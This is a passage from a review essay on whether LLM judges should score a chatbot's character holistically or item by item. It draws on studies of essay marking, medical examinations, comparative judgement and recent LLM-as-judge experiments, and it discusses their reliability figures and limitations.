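| Pairs of teachers giving exactly the same grade | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.41 |
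| Average rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Grades within one step of each other | 94% | 90% |

However, "analytic" has an unusual meaning here. The teachers in that group graded each text as it arrived over a semester, then used those grades to decide on an overall grade for each pupil. The holistic group received all 16 texts at once. The experiment therefore divided the evidence by text rather than by criterion, and every grade was holistic in the sense used for character scoring. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to compare scoring each conversation before grading the model with grading the model directly from a stack of transcripts. The result favours the first procedure, which Anthropic already uses in its audits by scoring each session.

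The study may also overstate the difference. The analytic group saw the pupils' work on several occasions, and familiarity alone could have made their grades more similar. Jönsson and Balan report a significant difference in the rank correlations, but they calculated it from pairs of teachers, which aren't independent because each teacher appears in many pairs. There were only four pupils, and nearly all the teachers ranked them in the same order, so the study mostly measured where teachers set the boundaries between grades.

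In their written reasons, the two groups of teachers mentioned much the same qualities, about equally often, and largely agreed on each pupil's strengths and weaknesses. They disagreed about what grade those strengths and weaknesses deserved. Jönsson and Balan suggest that teachers may attach different weights to the same criteria. If so, this directly supports the argument that a developer should fix the weights in advance. However, the same pattern would appear if some teachers graded more severely than others, and fixed weights wouldn't remove that difference.

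In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) studied four years of real university marking. Two assessors independently scored each bioscience essay, using a holistic description of the grades for 212 essays and an analytic one for 62. Every assessor gave both overall and separate scores, which didn't differ significantly for the same essay under either description. Experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than less experienced ones.

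The title is stronger than this design can support. One person gave both scores to each essay, so the first could easily have influenced the second. Finding no difference in the scores also doesn't show that two assessors would agree equally well with either method. If the more experienced assessor has more say in the final grade, some of the agreement results from that. The finding about experience is still plausible, and it suggests that the choice of judge may matter more than the choice of rubric.

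Reviews of the wider literature have not settled the matter. In a 2007 review of 75 studies, Jonsson and Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, written for the specific task, and accompanied by examples or training. Yet most of the assessments they reviewed fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. They also concluded that a rubric alone doesn't make a judgement valid. Brookhart and Chen were more optimistic in a later review, provided that the criteria are clear and the raters well trained.

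In *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, Ellison (2026) could not determine which kind of rubric works best. The review covered 63 studies from 21 countries and more than 40 subjects, but many described their rubrics too vaguely to classify. Ellison focused mainly on students' results and on what students and staff thought of the feedback, so even clearer descriptions would not have settled the question of agreement between markers. Research on LLM judges would have a similar problem if papers didn't print their prompts, because readers would have to guess what the judge was asked.

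### Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

Medical schools have compared the two approaches for scoring how a person behaves, which is closer to character than an essay is. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move between stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner watches and fills in a form. A checklist records whether the candidate did particular things, such as asking about allergies, while a global rating scale records how well the candidate did something broad, such as organising the interview.

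Global rating scales often have several items, so they aren't always strictly holistic. The medical studies mostly compare many narrow yes-or-no items with a few broad graded ones. For a chatbot, a narrow item might be "did the reply acknowledge the user's feelings?" and a broad one might be "how warm was the reply, from 1 to 5?"

Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested both methods of scoring in an examination of surgical skill. Expert examiners' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores and did better on the study's tests of validity. Having examiners complete a checklist as well didn't improve their global ratings. This is some evidence against the view that attending carefully to the parts improves judgement of the whole, although expert surgeons may already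 attend to the right parts without a checklist.

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family doctors each carried out two 15-minute interviews with actors. The practising doctors did significantly better than the other two groups on the global ratings but significantly worse on the checklists.

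The usual explanation is that a checklist rewards thoroughness. A beginner works through every question in the textbook, while an experienced doctor notices something in the first answer, follows it up and skips whatever no longer matters. If the checklist gives a point for each question asked, the experienced doctor loses points for being efficient. A chatbot could lose points in the same way. A reply that asks the one question a distressed user needs might fail items for offering options, summarising the problem and suggesting support, while a worse reply that does all three would pass them.

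But the experiment doesn't establish that the doctors' interviews were better. The researchers asked both groups for a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Examiners can often guess who is a student and who has practised for years, and a confident manner may raise a global rating even if it doesn't help the patient. It is safest to conclude only that these checklists missed something the examiners responded to, which may have been skill, manner, or both.

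Later evidence is kinder to checklists. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales in simulation-based assessment*, found 45 studies that had used both forms. They pooled the reliabilities:

| | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Consistency between items | 0.92 | 0.66 |
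| Consistency between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed about equally well with either. Checklists also distinguished between levels of training better than earlier work had suggested. The pooled correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.76. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two rater reliabilities, to correct roughly for disagreement between raters, gives

$$\frac{0.76}{\sqrt{0.78\times0.81}}=0.96$$

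so the two forms seem to rank candidates in nearly the same order. This is an upper-end estimate, because the pooled figures come from different sets of studies, and an examiner who fills in both forms may let one affect the other.

The difference between stations matters most for character, since a trait should show up in more than one situation. Global ratings did better, but they may not have detected anything deeper. A global scale can use the same questions at every station, while each task needs its own checklist, so checklist scores vary partly because the questions do. A developer who writes new yes-or-no items for every prompt can expect the same variation, and might keep a few broad items constant across prompts for comparison.

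About half of the 45 studies concerned surgery, and most of the rest concerned other technical procedures. Markers can tell whether a surgeon clamped an artery more easily than whether a chatbot was condescending, so the checklist agreement of 0.81 is probably higher than we should expect for character items. Hodges and colleagues' interviews are more similar to character scoring, and checklists did worst there.

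### Comparative judgement

Some markers are harsher than others, which is a problem for both holistic and analytic scoring. Comparative judgement avoids it by asking judges only which of two essays is better, because a harsh judge and a generous one can agree on that. A statistical model then turns the comparisons into a scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people judge more reliably when they compare two things than when they rate one alone.

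The usual model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, gives each piece of work $i$ a quality $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Two equally good essays each win half the time. An essay that is ahead by 1 on this scale should win 73% of the time, and one that is ahead by 2 should win 88%. Software then finds the quality scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. The method is holistic, even when the judges have a list of criteria.

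Studies of comparative judgement usually report scale separation reliability, $(s^2-e^2)/s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the estimated qualities and $e^2$ is the average squared error of those estimates. It estimates the share of the variance that comes from real differences in quality. Values above 0.9 are common. *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?* (Sievers, 2023) cites a review by Verhavert and colleagues that found a reliability of 0.7 with about 13 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.9 with 26 to 37.

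Sievers compared all three methods on the same 30 short student answers. First-year psychology students at Groningen gave each answer one overall rating, or rated it on eight descriptors, or compared answers in pairs. The reported reliabilities were 0.45 for overall ratings, 0.39 for separate ratings and 0.95 for comparisons. This looks like a rout, but the first two figures are for a single rater and the last is for the whole panel. Sievers warns that the coefficients aren't alike. The Spearman-Brown formula puts them on a more equal footing:

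| | Overall rating | Eight separate ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 48 | 44 | 43 |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.45 | 0.39 | Not given |
| Reliability of the whole panel | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average time per rater, in minutes | 32 | 51 | 41 |

Comparisons had no advantage here once the panels were similar in size. The overall rating was the quickest method and at least as reliable as the others, although the difference between 0.45 and 0.39 is well within the margin of error. Sievers suggests that tiredness may have hurt the separate ratings, which took longest and which raters found more complex than overall ratings. An LLM judge doesn't get tired in that sense. The raters were also beginners with little training, so experts might do better with any of the methods. Other studies Sievers cites found comparisons more reliable than overall marks and, in one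 case, less reliable than analytic marks.

A more serious criticism is that the way the software chooses pairs can greatly inflate the reliability figure. Adaptive comparative judgement pairs essays that have done about equally well so far, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one teaches little. In *Investigating the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that this method can make even judges who choose at random appear to agree on a scale.

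Adaptive pairing can make random judgments look consistent by avoiding comparisons that could contradict earlier results. Suppose four essays are equally good and judges decide by tossing a coin. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. An adaptive system then pairs the winners, A and C, and the losers, B and D. Whatever happens next, the results fit a consistent ranking. If A and B win, for example, A is top and D is bottom. If the system instead chose the second round's pairs at random, it might repeat A against B, and the coin might reverse the result. Or it might pair A with D and B with C, and wins for D and B would produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. In this example, random pairing produces a contradiction a third of the time, averaged over the three possible ways of pairing the essays, while adaptive pairing never does.

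More rounds of adaptive pairing do produce contradictions, but the early chance results still stretch the scale, and the formula counts the stretch as real. Sievers's study used random comparisons, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing pairs at random, which is affordable with LLM judges, or can have two separate groups of judges run the whole procedure and correlate the resulting scales.

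Like any pairwise comparison, comparative judgement can't show whether the winner is good enough. For a release decision, the set would have to include a few reference models that the developer has already judged acceptable or unacceptable.

### A dependable total with undependable parts

Sadler objected that markers interpret the same criterion differently. The Korean study *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* shows how far they can do so while still appearing to agree. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on its 16 criteria. Six essays were by school students and 24 by language models. The figures below are intraclass correlations for absolute agreement:

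| | One reader | Average of three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total out of 100 | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| Organisation | 0.621 | 0.831 |
| Creative content | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| Creative expression | 0.158 | 0.361 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.091 | 0.231 |

For the last three criteria, the 95% intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no agreement at all, even though most people would accept 0.821 as dependable. Those three criteria also most resemble character, since judging whether a sentence sounds natural or like a translation is much like judging whether a chatbot sounds sincere or scripted.

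The readers' disagreement about natural phrasing was partly systematic. One gave every language model a higher average than the students, and another gave every language model a lower one. Averaging over the three readers put the students ahead, but that average combines opposite opinions. The scale may have contributed to the disagreement, since it listed only two scores, 0 for inappropriate and 5 for appropriate. However, the criterion for appropriate register used the same two scores, and on it the readers gave language-model essays full marks in 70 of 72 ratings.

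Adding up 16 criteria cancels some of the disagreement between readers, as expected from the Spearman-Brown formula. The choice of essays also raised the reliability, because an intraclass correlation is higher when the essays differ widely. Essays by language models averaged 71.79 and those by students averaged 53.44. The published averages and spreads imply that this gap accounts for a little under half of the variation in the essays' scores. Without the gap, and with the same disagreement between readers, the reliability of the three-reader total would fall from 0.82 to about 0.67.

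Two formal criteria, register and spelling with related conventions, accounted for 8.19 points of the 18.35-point gap. Every reader gave every language-model essay full marks for spelling. The readers had also learned the sources of an earlier set of essays before they helped write the rubric, and they recorded a guess about each new essay's source while scoring it. A shared idea of how machine-written essays look and what scores they deserve would also make the readers' totals agree.

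The study had only three readers, all from one department, and six student essays, so its exact coefficients won't carry over to other panels. But it shows why a developer should report agreement for each character item as well as for the total. All three readers ranked the students' essays below those of every language model, but two ranked Qwen2 first and the third preferred GPT-4o. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model needs raters to agree on finer differences, like those among the language models here.

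## Whether separate items bring LLM judges closer to human judgement

Most studies of human markers measured whether the markers agreed with one another. A developer who uses an LLM judge also needs its scores to match human scores. Supporters of separate items expect narrower questions to produce a closer match. Several recent studies have tested this, and their results depend a good deal on which human score they used as the target and how they combined the items.

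### Which human score to compare with

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges on two tasks. In the first, instruction following, five language models had each responded to 50 instructions, and three experts had given every response an overall score from 1 to 5. The experts had also answered yes-or-no questions written for each instruction, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description. The two LLM judges also gave overall scores and answered the questions.

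GPT-4o's overall scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall scores. For the yes-or-no questions, tau was 0.464 when GPT-4o answered each in its own call and 0.167 when it answered them all in one call. Llama's figures, in the same order, were 0.470, 0.445 and 0.166. When all the questions were in one call, the judges strongly favoured answering yes.

These figures don't necessarily count against separate items, because each compares a judge's scores with human scores of the same kind. The 0.464 measures how well GPT-4o's answers to the questions matched the experts' answers, not how well a total of those answers would match the experts' overall opinion. The total could match even if the individual answers were mediocre, because adding them up cancels some of the errors.

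The two kinds of tau also have different upper limits. The item taus appear to come from individual yes-or-no answers, which leave at least about half of all pairs tied. If half of the experts' answers are yes, a judge that gives every yes a higher probability than every no can reach a tau of only $\sqrt{2\times0.5\times0.5}=0.71$. If 80% are yes, the limit is 0.57.

An appendix to the paper compares the judge's item totals with experts' overall scores, which is the comparison a developer would want. The item total is the share of questions that the judge answered with yes. GPT-4o's total had a tau of 0.474 with the experts' overall scores when it used separate calls, and 0.34 when it used one. This gap is much smaller than in the first set of figures, but GPT-4o's own overall score was still closer to the experts' scores, with a tau of 0.536. Llama's total from separate calls had a tau of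 0.421, compared with 0.470 for its overall score. Huynh and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between overall scores and totals could be due to chance.

The experts' own answers help explain the result. The share of questions they answered yes correlated with their overall scores at a tau of 0.534. So even a judge that copied the experts' item answers exactly would have come no closer to their overall scores than GPT-4o did by giving a single score. Either the overall scores reflected something the questions missed, or a plain share was a poor way to combine the answers because some requirements matter more than others. Huynh and colleagues suggest the second explanation, but they didn't try other weights.

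The second task was scoring school essays from a public collection, written for three prompts. One group of readers had given the essays overall scores, and other raters had later scored separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. Huynh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's overall scores with the human overall scores, and its item scores with the human item scores. On prompt 1, GPT-4o matched people better on four of five separate items (0.45 to 0.50) than on the overall score (0.44). On prompts 4 and 6, it matched them better on the overall score than on any item scored in its own call.

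For people's overall essay scores, the fairest comparison gives the judge three example essays or responses in both versions, because the original overall prompts for essays contained 10 to 18 examples and the item prompts contained none. These are the values of tau with the human overall score, with each item in its own call:

| | GPT-4o, overall score | GPT-4o, items | Llama, overall score | Llama, items |
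|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |
| Essay prompt 1 | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Essay prompt 4 | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Essay prompt 6 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |

The two methods nearly tie on essays, apart from Llama on prompt 1. The items might have done better with a different aggregation rule. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. Under that rule, an essay with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 doesn't count as better than one with five 3s, although its total is 22 against 15. They chose the rule because it assumes nothing about weights, and they describe the result as a lower bound. The items also came from a different rubric. Readers giving overall scores on prompt 1 had instructions to ignore spelling and grammar, while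 one of the five items measured them.

On instruction following, the overall score clearly agrees with human judgement more closely than the separate items do. The examples may have favoured the overall score, because they raised its agreement with people but included different yes-or-no questions from the ones the judge had to answer.

How closely a judge can match people also depends on how much people agree with one another. On instruction following, GPT-4o's overall score had a tau of 0.79 with the experts where all three gave the same score, 0.56 where two did, and 0.22 where all three differed. Experts probably agree most about very good and very bad responses, which are also the easiest to rank, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of agreement. But all three gave the same score to only about a quarter of the responses, even though instruction following is a fairly definite quality.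 People are likely to agree less about whether a chatbot is condescending. If a judge's character scores match a panel's poorly, the developer should check how well the panel's members agree before blaming the judge.

### Where judges are harsher than people

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, a larger study, seems to favour overall scores more strongly. It compared scores from five open models with human scores on about 40,000 essays from three datasets. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 on the dataset with overall scores. On the two datasets with separate trait scores, its best averages were 0.41 over three traits and 0.32 over six.

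However, each dataset had only one kind of scoring. American school students wrote the essays with overall scores, and people learning English wrote the essays scored on six traits, which had different raters and a different scale. The lower figures could come from any of these differences. The researchers also didn't add up the trait scores, so the study doesn't show whether a total would match an overall human score.

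On the learners' essays, the judge's trait scores agreed with human scores most on cohesion and least on grammar, conventions (such as punctuation) and phraseology. This may be surprising, since grammar has rules and cohesion is a matter of impression. The judge marked grammar and conventions about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that people forgive errors as long as the message is clear.

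Much of the poor agreement is therefore severity, which a developer can correct. Weighted kappa with squared penalties equals

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+d^2}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the judge's and the human scores, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations, and $d$ is the difference between their means. For grammar, the standard deviations are 0.54 and 0.69 and the difference is 1.04, so $d^2$ makes up more than half of the denominator. Setting $d$ to zero gives an estimate of what kappa would be if the developer added a constant to the judge's scores:

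| Score, using a short prompt | Judge's average minus people's | Kappa | Estimated kappa after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Overall score (other dataset) | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over two parts of each dataset. Even so, correcting for severity removes most of the gap between the worst traits and the overall score. For the learners' essays, five essays were enough to detect the bias in nearly every combination of model, trait and prompt, although measuring it precisely would take more.

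An LLM judge may score character harshly in the same way, for example by penalising every stock phrase in a reply when users hardly notice them. The developer could correct for this by collecting some human ratings for each item, which is mainly worth doing when a release depends on meeting a fixed threshold.

The study also compared short prompts, which gave only the names of the traits, with long ones that included the full rubric. With the long prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with human raters rose from 0.53 to 0.60 on overall scores but fell from 0.32 to 0.24 on the six traits. Huynh and colleagues, however, found that adding context and examples to each item's prompt usually improved GPT-4o's agreement on essays. They gave the judge one item at a time, and an explanation given in the larger study is that six long descriptions at once may have interfered with one another. If so, detailed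 guidance is less likely to reduce agreement when each item is scored in a separate call.

### Checking what a reply leaves out

A developer can also split the reply instead of the criteria, by having the judge break it into claims and check each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on factual answers. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Zhang compared four sets of instructions, which told the judge to list the candidate's claims and look for them in the reference, to list the reference's claims and look for them in the candidate, to do both, or to assess the whole candidate against a short rubric. Each version used one call and produced one verdict, so the judge had to combine its findings itself.

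The target was not human opinion. Zhang constructed the labels from existing question sets. One of these, ASQA, contains ambiguous questions whose full answer has to cover several meanings. A copy of the reference counted as fully supported, and an answer covering only the first half of the meanings counted as partly supported, even though everything in it was correct. The judges' accuracy on 400 such answers was as follows:

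| What the judge checked | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens per call, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% | 475 |
| The whole candidate | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 81.0% | 410 |
| Claims from the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | Not tested | 526 |
| Both lists of claims | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | Not tested | 701 |

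The overall judgement beat claim-by-claim checking of the candidate answer by 7 to 16 points, and checking claims from the reference answer beat both. A judge that checks only the claims in an answer isn't prompted to look for what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half-answers as incomplete when it listed their claims, and 87% when it listed the reference's claims. In a smaller test, telling judges to consider completeness while they checked the candidate's claims didn't eliminate the gap. Checking the candidate's claims did as well as the overall judgement, or slightly better, on questions where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, which required the judge to notice an error rather than an omission.

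The experiment's output format put the verdict before the lists of claims, so a judge that kept to this order gave its verdict before writing any list. This limits what the experiment shows about splitting, because a judge that wrote the lists first might do better with them.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a good answer. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers and accepted nine ASQA half-answers as fully supported because what they said was correct. Against these labels, checking the candidate's claims came first for all three judges (54 or 55 right out of 60), the overall judgement came second (52 or 53), and checking the reference's claims came last (50 to 52). Differences of one or two answers, labelled by one person, are weak evidence about which method people would prefer. But the reversal follows from the change of standard, since a judge that is good at spotting omissions will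 do worse when omissions don't count against an answer.

Omissions often matter for character. A judge that checked each sentence of the form-letter reply about the missed promotion would find sympathy, sensible advice, encouragement and an offer of help, none of them very wrong. It might not notice that the reply ignores the most painful detail: the user trained the person who got the job. To spot this, the judge needs some idea of what a better reply would contain. In Zhang's experiment the reference supplied that, but nobody has a full reference list for character. The closest substitute is a developer's written description of the intended character, which can't cover what a good reply to each message should include.

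Zhang's overall judge also relied on the reference. When Zhang cut the reference short, accuracy on ASQA fell by 20 to 24 points for both overall judgement and checking the candidate's claims. Overall judgement may lose its advantage over claim-by-claim checking when there is no reference.

One remedy is to build a partial reference for each conversation. Shen and colleagues' method comes close to this, because a model writes the items after reading several sample answers. A developer could have the model note what the best sample replies respond to in the user's message. The judge might then penalise good replies for differing from the reference. In another of Zhang's tests, two Claude models wrote their own answers to ASQA questions, and judges that checked the reference's claims accepted only 16% to 38% of the untruncated answers. Some of those answers were incomplete. But a judge of character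 with a list of ten things that a kind reply might do could mark down the better reply about the promotion, which is short and whose only explicit sympathy is "anyone would be angry".

### What splitting costs

Companies charge for LLM judges by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. On ASQA, checking the reference's claims took 28% to 29% more tokens than the overall judgement, which seems worth paying for a gain of 12 to 21 points in accuracy. On a set of questions with long lists of answers, it took 63% to 69% more tokens and barely improved accuracy, because the overall judgement was already right more than 99% of the time. Making both lists more than doubled the cost on those questions, and on ASQA it was less accurate than checking the reference's claims alone.

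Zhang's figures are for single calls. Separate calls cost more because the judge rereads the conversation for every item. With a 3,000-token conversation and ten items, the judge reads at least 30,000 tokens instead of about 3,000, although some companies discount repeated text. For the same money, the developer could get an overall score for about ten conversations, which may well be the better use of a small budget.

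For short texts, the cost may not matter much. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected about 130,000 scores from five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, for about $237. Scoring transcripts of long test sessions would cost far more per score.

### Judges that agree with one another

Han and Kim tested whether clearer criteria bring five LLM judges closer to people. They used news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogues that people had already rated. A model split the definition of each quality into sub-criteria, and Han and Kim identified the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those without seeing any human ratings. For each quality, the judges read the full list of sub-criteria and gave a single score. Han and Kim compared the judges' average score, or their majority verdict for the medical conversations, with the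 human ratings.

On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement with the human experts didn't improve; tau was 0.501 before the rewrite and 0.494 after. When Claude instead rewrote an equal number of sub-criteria randomly chosen from the rest, agreement among the judges didn't rise, but tau with the experts was 0.516. The difference between 0.494 and 0.516 is just within what chance could produce.

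The dialogue ratings are the closest to ratings of character, because people rated qualities such as how natural and engaging the replies were. Rewriting the disputed sub-criteria for the dialogues made little difference to agreement among the judges (0.66 to 0.69) or to the correlation with people's ratings (0.730 to 0.735). On the medical conversations, it improved neither.

A likely reason is that judges can disagree about a criterion because it has two reasonable meanings. Rewriting the criterion makes them all use the same meaning, but without human ratings nobody knows whether people meant that one. Suppose a developer clarifies "isn't condescending" as "doesn't explain terms that the user already knows". Judges would then agree much more often, even if users find the model condescending because it praises their questions. The experiment also has a bias, since the model that rewrote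 the criteria and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may read a text in similar ways.

Han and Kim also tested the list of sub-criteria without rewriting. Agreement with people was the same as with the original guidelines on the medical conversations and the dialogues, and tau was 0.02 lower on the summaries, which is within the margin of error. More detailed guidance for a single score made no clear difference, perhaps because the original guidelines already explained the qualities well enough.

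In preliminary checks, two LLM judges wrongly passed a reply on a medical criterion that requires the reply not to ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed because it consisted of follow-up questions, then recorded a pass. GPT-6 Luna recorded a pass without an explanation. This mistake could easily affect character rubrics, which contain many negative items, such as "avoids lecturing". A developer can test for it by giving the judge a few replies that obviously fail.

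Agreement between repeated runs of one judge is no better evidence of validity. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges choose the better of two replies in three benchmarks. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, almost always gave the same verdict when asked again. But when the researchers showed them each pair in both orders, they chose the reply in one position 63% and 69% of the time, respectively. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time.

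Norman and colleagues also warn against reporting raw agreement between judges and people. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot replies with human preferences, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap. The best judge had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which would imply 69% agreement by chance. That is too high for labels that are fairly balanced (first reply better, second reply better, or a tie). The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them, so the judges may have been particularly poor at recognising ties. This would matter to a developer comparing two versions of a model, because people will often find their replies equally good.

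A judge that does well at one kind of judgement may do badly at another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where the better answer is the correct one. The best kappa was 0.51 for preferences and 0.88 for correctness. Judging character is closer to judging preferences than correctness, so a developer shouldn't choose a character judge by its record on factual questions.

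### Objective and subjective criteria

Splitting should help most where the items are more objective than the overall question. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, collected data that allow a check. They trained a model to write research plans and had experts compare its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals in machine learning. Three experts judged each pair, both overall and on five criteria, and three LLM judges did the same. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts' majority, first as a percentage and then as kappa:

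| Which plan is better? | GPT-5 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 75% (0.44) | 74% (0.27) | 50% (0.08) |
| Addresses the requirements | 84% (0.33) | 84% (0.26) | 78% (−0.09) |
| Soundness | 81% (0.32) | 77% (0.03) | 70% (0.05) |
| Likely outcomes | 79% (0.41) | 76% (0.01) | 55% (−0.05) |
| Feasibility | 71% (0.23) | 63% (0.16) | 73% (0.20) |
| Clear to execute | 66% (0.33) | 50% (0.09) | 64% (0.22) |

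Goel and colleagues point out that the judges generally agree with experts more on objective criteria, such as whether a plan addresses the requirements, than on subjective ones, such as whether it is clear to execute. All three judges show this pattern in percentage agreement, but when agreement is measured by kappa, GPT-5 does equally well on both criteria and Claude does better on the subjective one. The percentages are misleading because the experts preferred the trained model's plan on requirements in 77% of their comparisons, so a judge that usually chose that plan would often match them even if it was poor at telling which plan was better. The experts were more evenly divided on clarity, so usually choosing that plan would not have helped there.

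GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with human judges on the overall question at least as well as on any single criterion. This is only weak evidence, because the margins of error on the overall kappas are about ±0.2. But these results give no reason to think that a judge needs narrower questions to match people's preferences, or that it will match them badly on a criterion just because the criterion is subjective.

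The judges and the experts also scored each plan on yes-or-no items written for its research goal. When most experts said that a plan failed an item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but when most said that it passed, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. The published figures imply that the experts passed about 84% of the items for the trained model's plans and 78% for the original's, so passing every item would have matched the experts far more often than any judge did. The experts and judges were probably applying different standards. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all, while the judges' usual grading rules failed any item for which the plan broke one of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient. Graders can therefore differ in severity even on yes-or-no items, because they still have to decide how fully a plan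 must satisfy an item to pass.

LLM judges can replace human markers on single items where that decision is easy. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, marked by two to five people. Most of the 103 criteria were yes-or-no questions about content, such as whether the student had named the most likely diagnosis. For 91 criteria, replacing one human marker with the best combination of LLM and prompt did not lower agreement within the group. For 90, an LLM also passed a statistical test of whether it could stand in for a human marker.

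Some character items are of this kind, such as whether a reply discourages the user from sending the email tonight. The researchers tried at least about 50 combinations on each task and reported the best one for each criterion, which makes the LLMs look better than they are because some combinations will do well by luck. A developer who selects judges this way should confirm the choice on fresh conversations. The German markers gave no separate overall mark, so we can't tell from the study whether a total of well-scored items would have matched their overall opinion of an answer.

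## Whether item scores measure separate things

A rubric with several items is useful only if the scores carry more information than one score would. Suppose a judge reads the form-letter reply about the missed promotion, dislikes the exclamation mark, and because of it gives 3 out of 5 for warmth, honesty, respect, practical help and tone. All five scores then reflect a single opinion. Adding them up won't cancel an error they all share, and a chart of them wouldn't show the reply's actual strengths and weaknesses.

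### Halo and true correlation

Psychologists use the term "halo" for the effect of a rater's general impression on ratings of separate qualities. Thorndike (1920) found it in ratings of army officers, where the correlations between different qualities were "too high and too even". For three of the raters, physique correlated on average 0.39 with leadership, 0.31 with intelligence and 0.28 with character. A strong body might well help an officer to lead, but it is hard to see why physique should correlate almost as strongly with intelligence. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, suggested rating everyone on one ability before starting on the next. Scoring each item in a separate call to an LLM judge applies the same idea.

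Two qualities may really go together, so a correlation between their scores doesn't prove halo. A well-trained chatbot may be both warmer and more honest than a badly trained one. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argued that researchers had not managed to separate true from illusory halo, and suggested a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. In the experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the rated qualities went together to very different degrees, but this had only a small effect on the correlations between their ratings. A correlation between warmth and honesty scores is therefore weak evidence of how closely the two are related in the model.

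The same problem affects internal consistency, a common measure of how far the scores on a rubric's items rise and fall together. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers by choosing which of ten claims each would contain, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. Internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so the figure mostly reflects how Zhu built the answers and shouldn't be read as the judge's reliability.

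The near-tie was partly luck, because independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the figure to about 0.47. The judge's errors instead clustered within answers and questions, which pushed the figure back up. Shared errors can therefore make a rubric look more reliable than it is.

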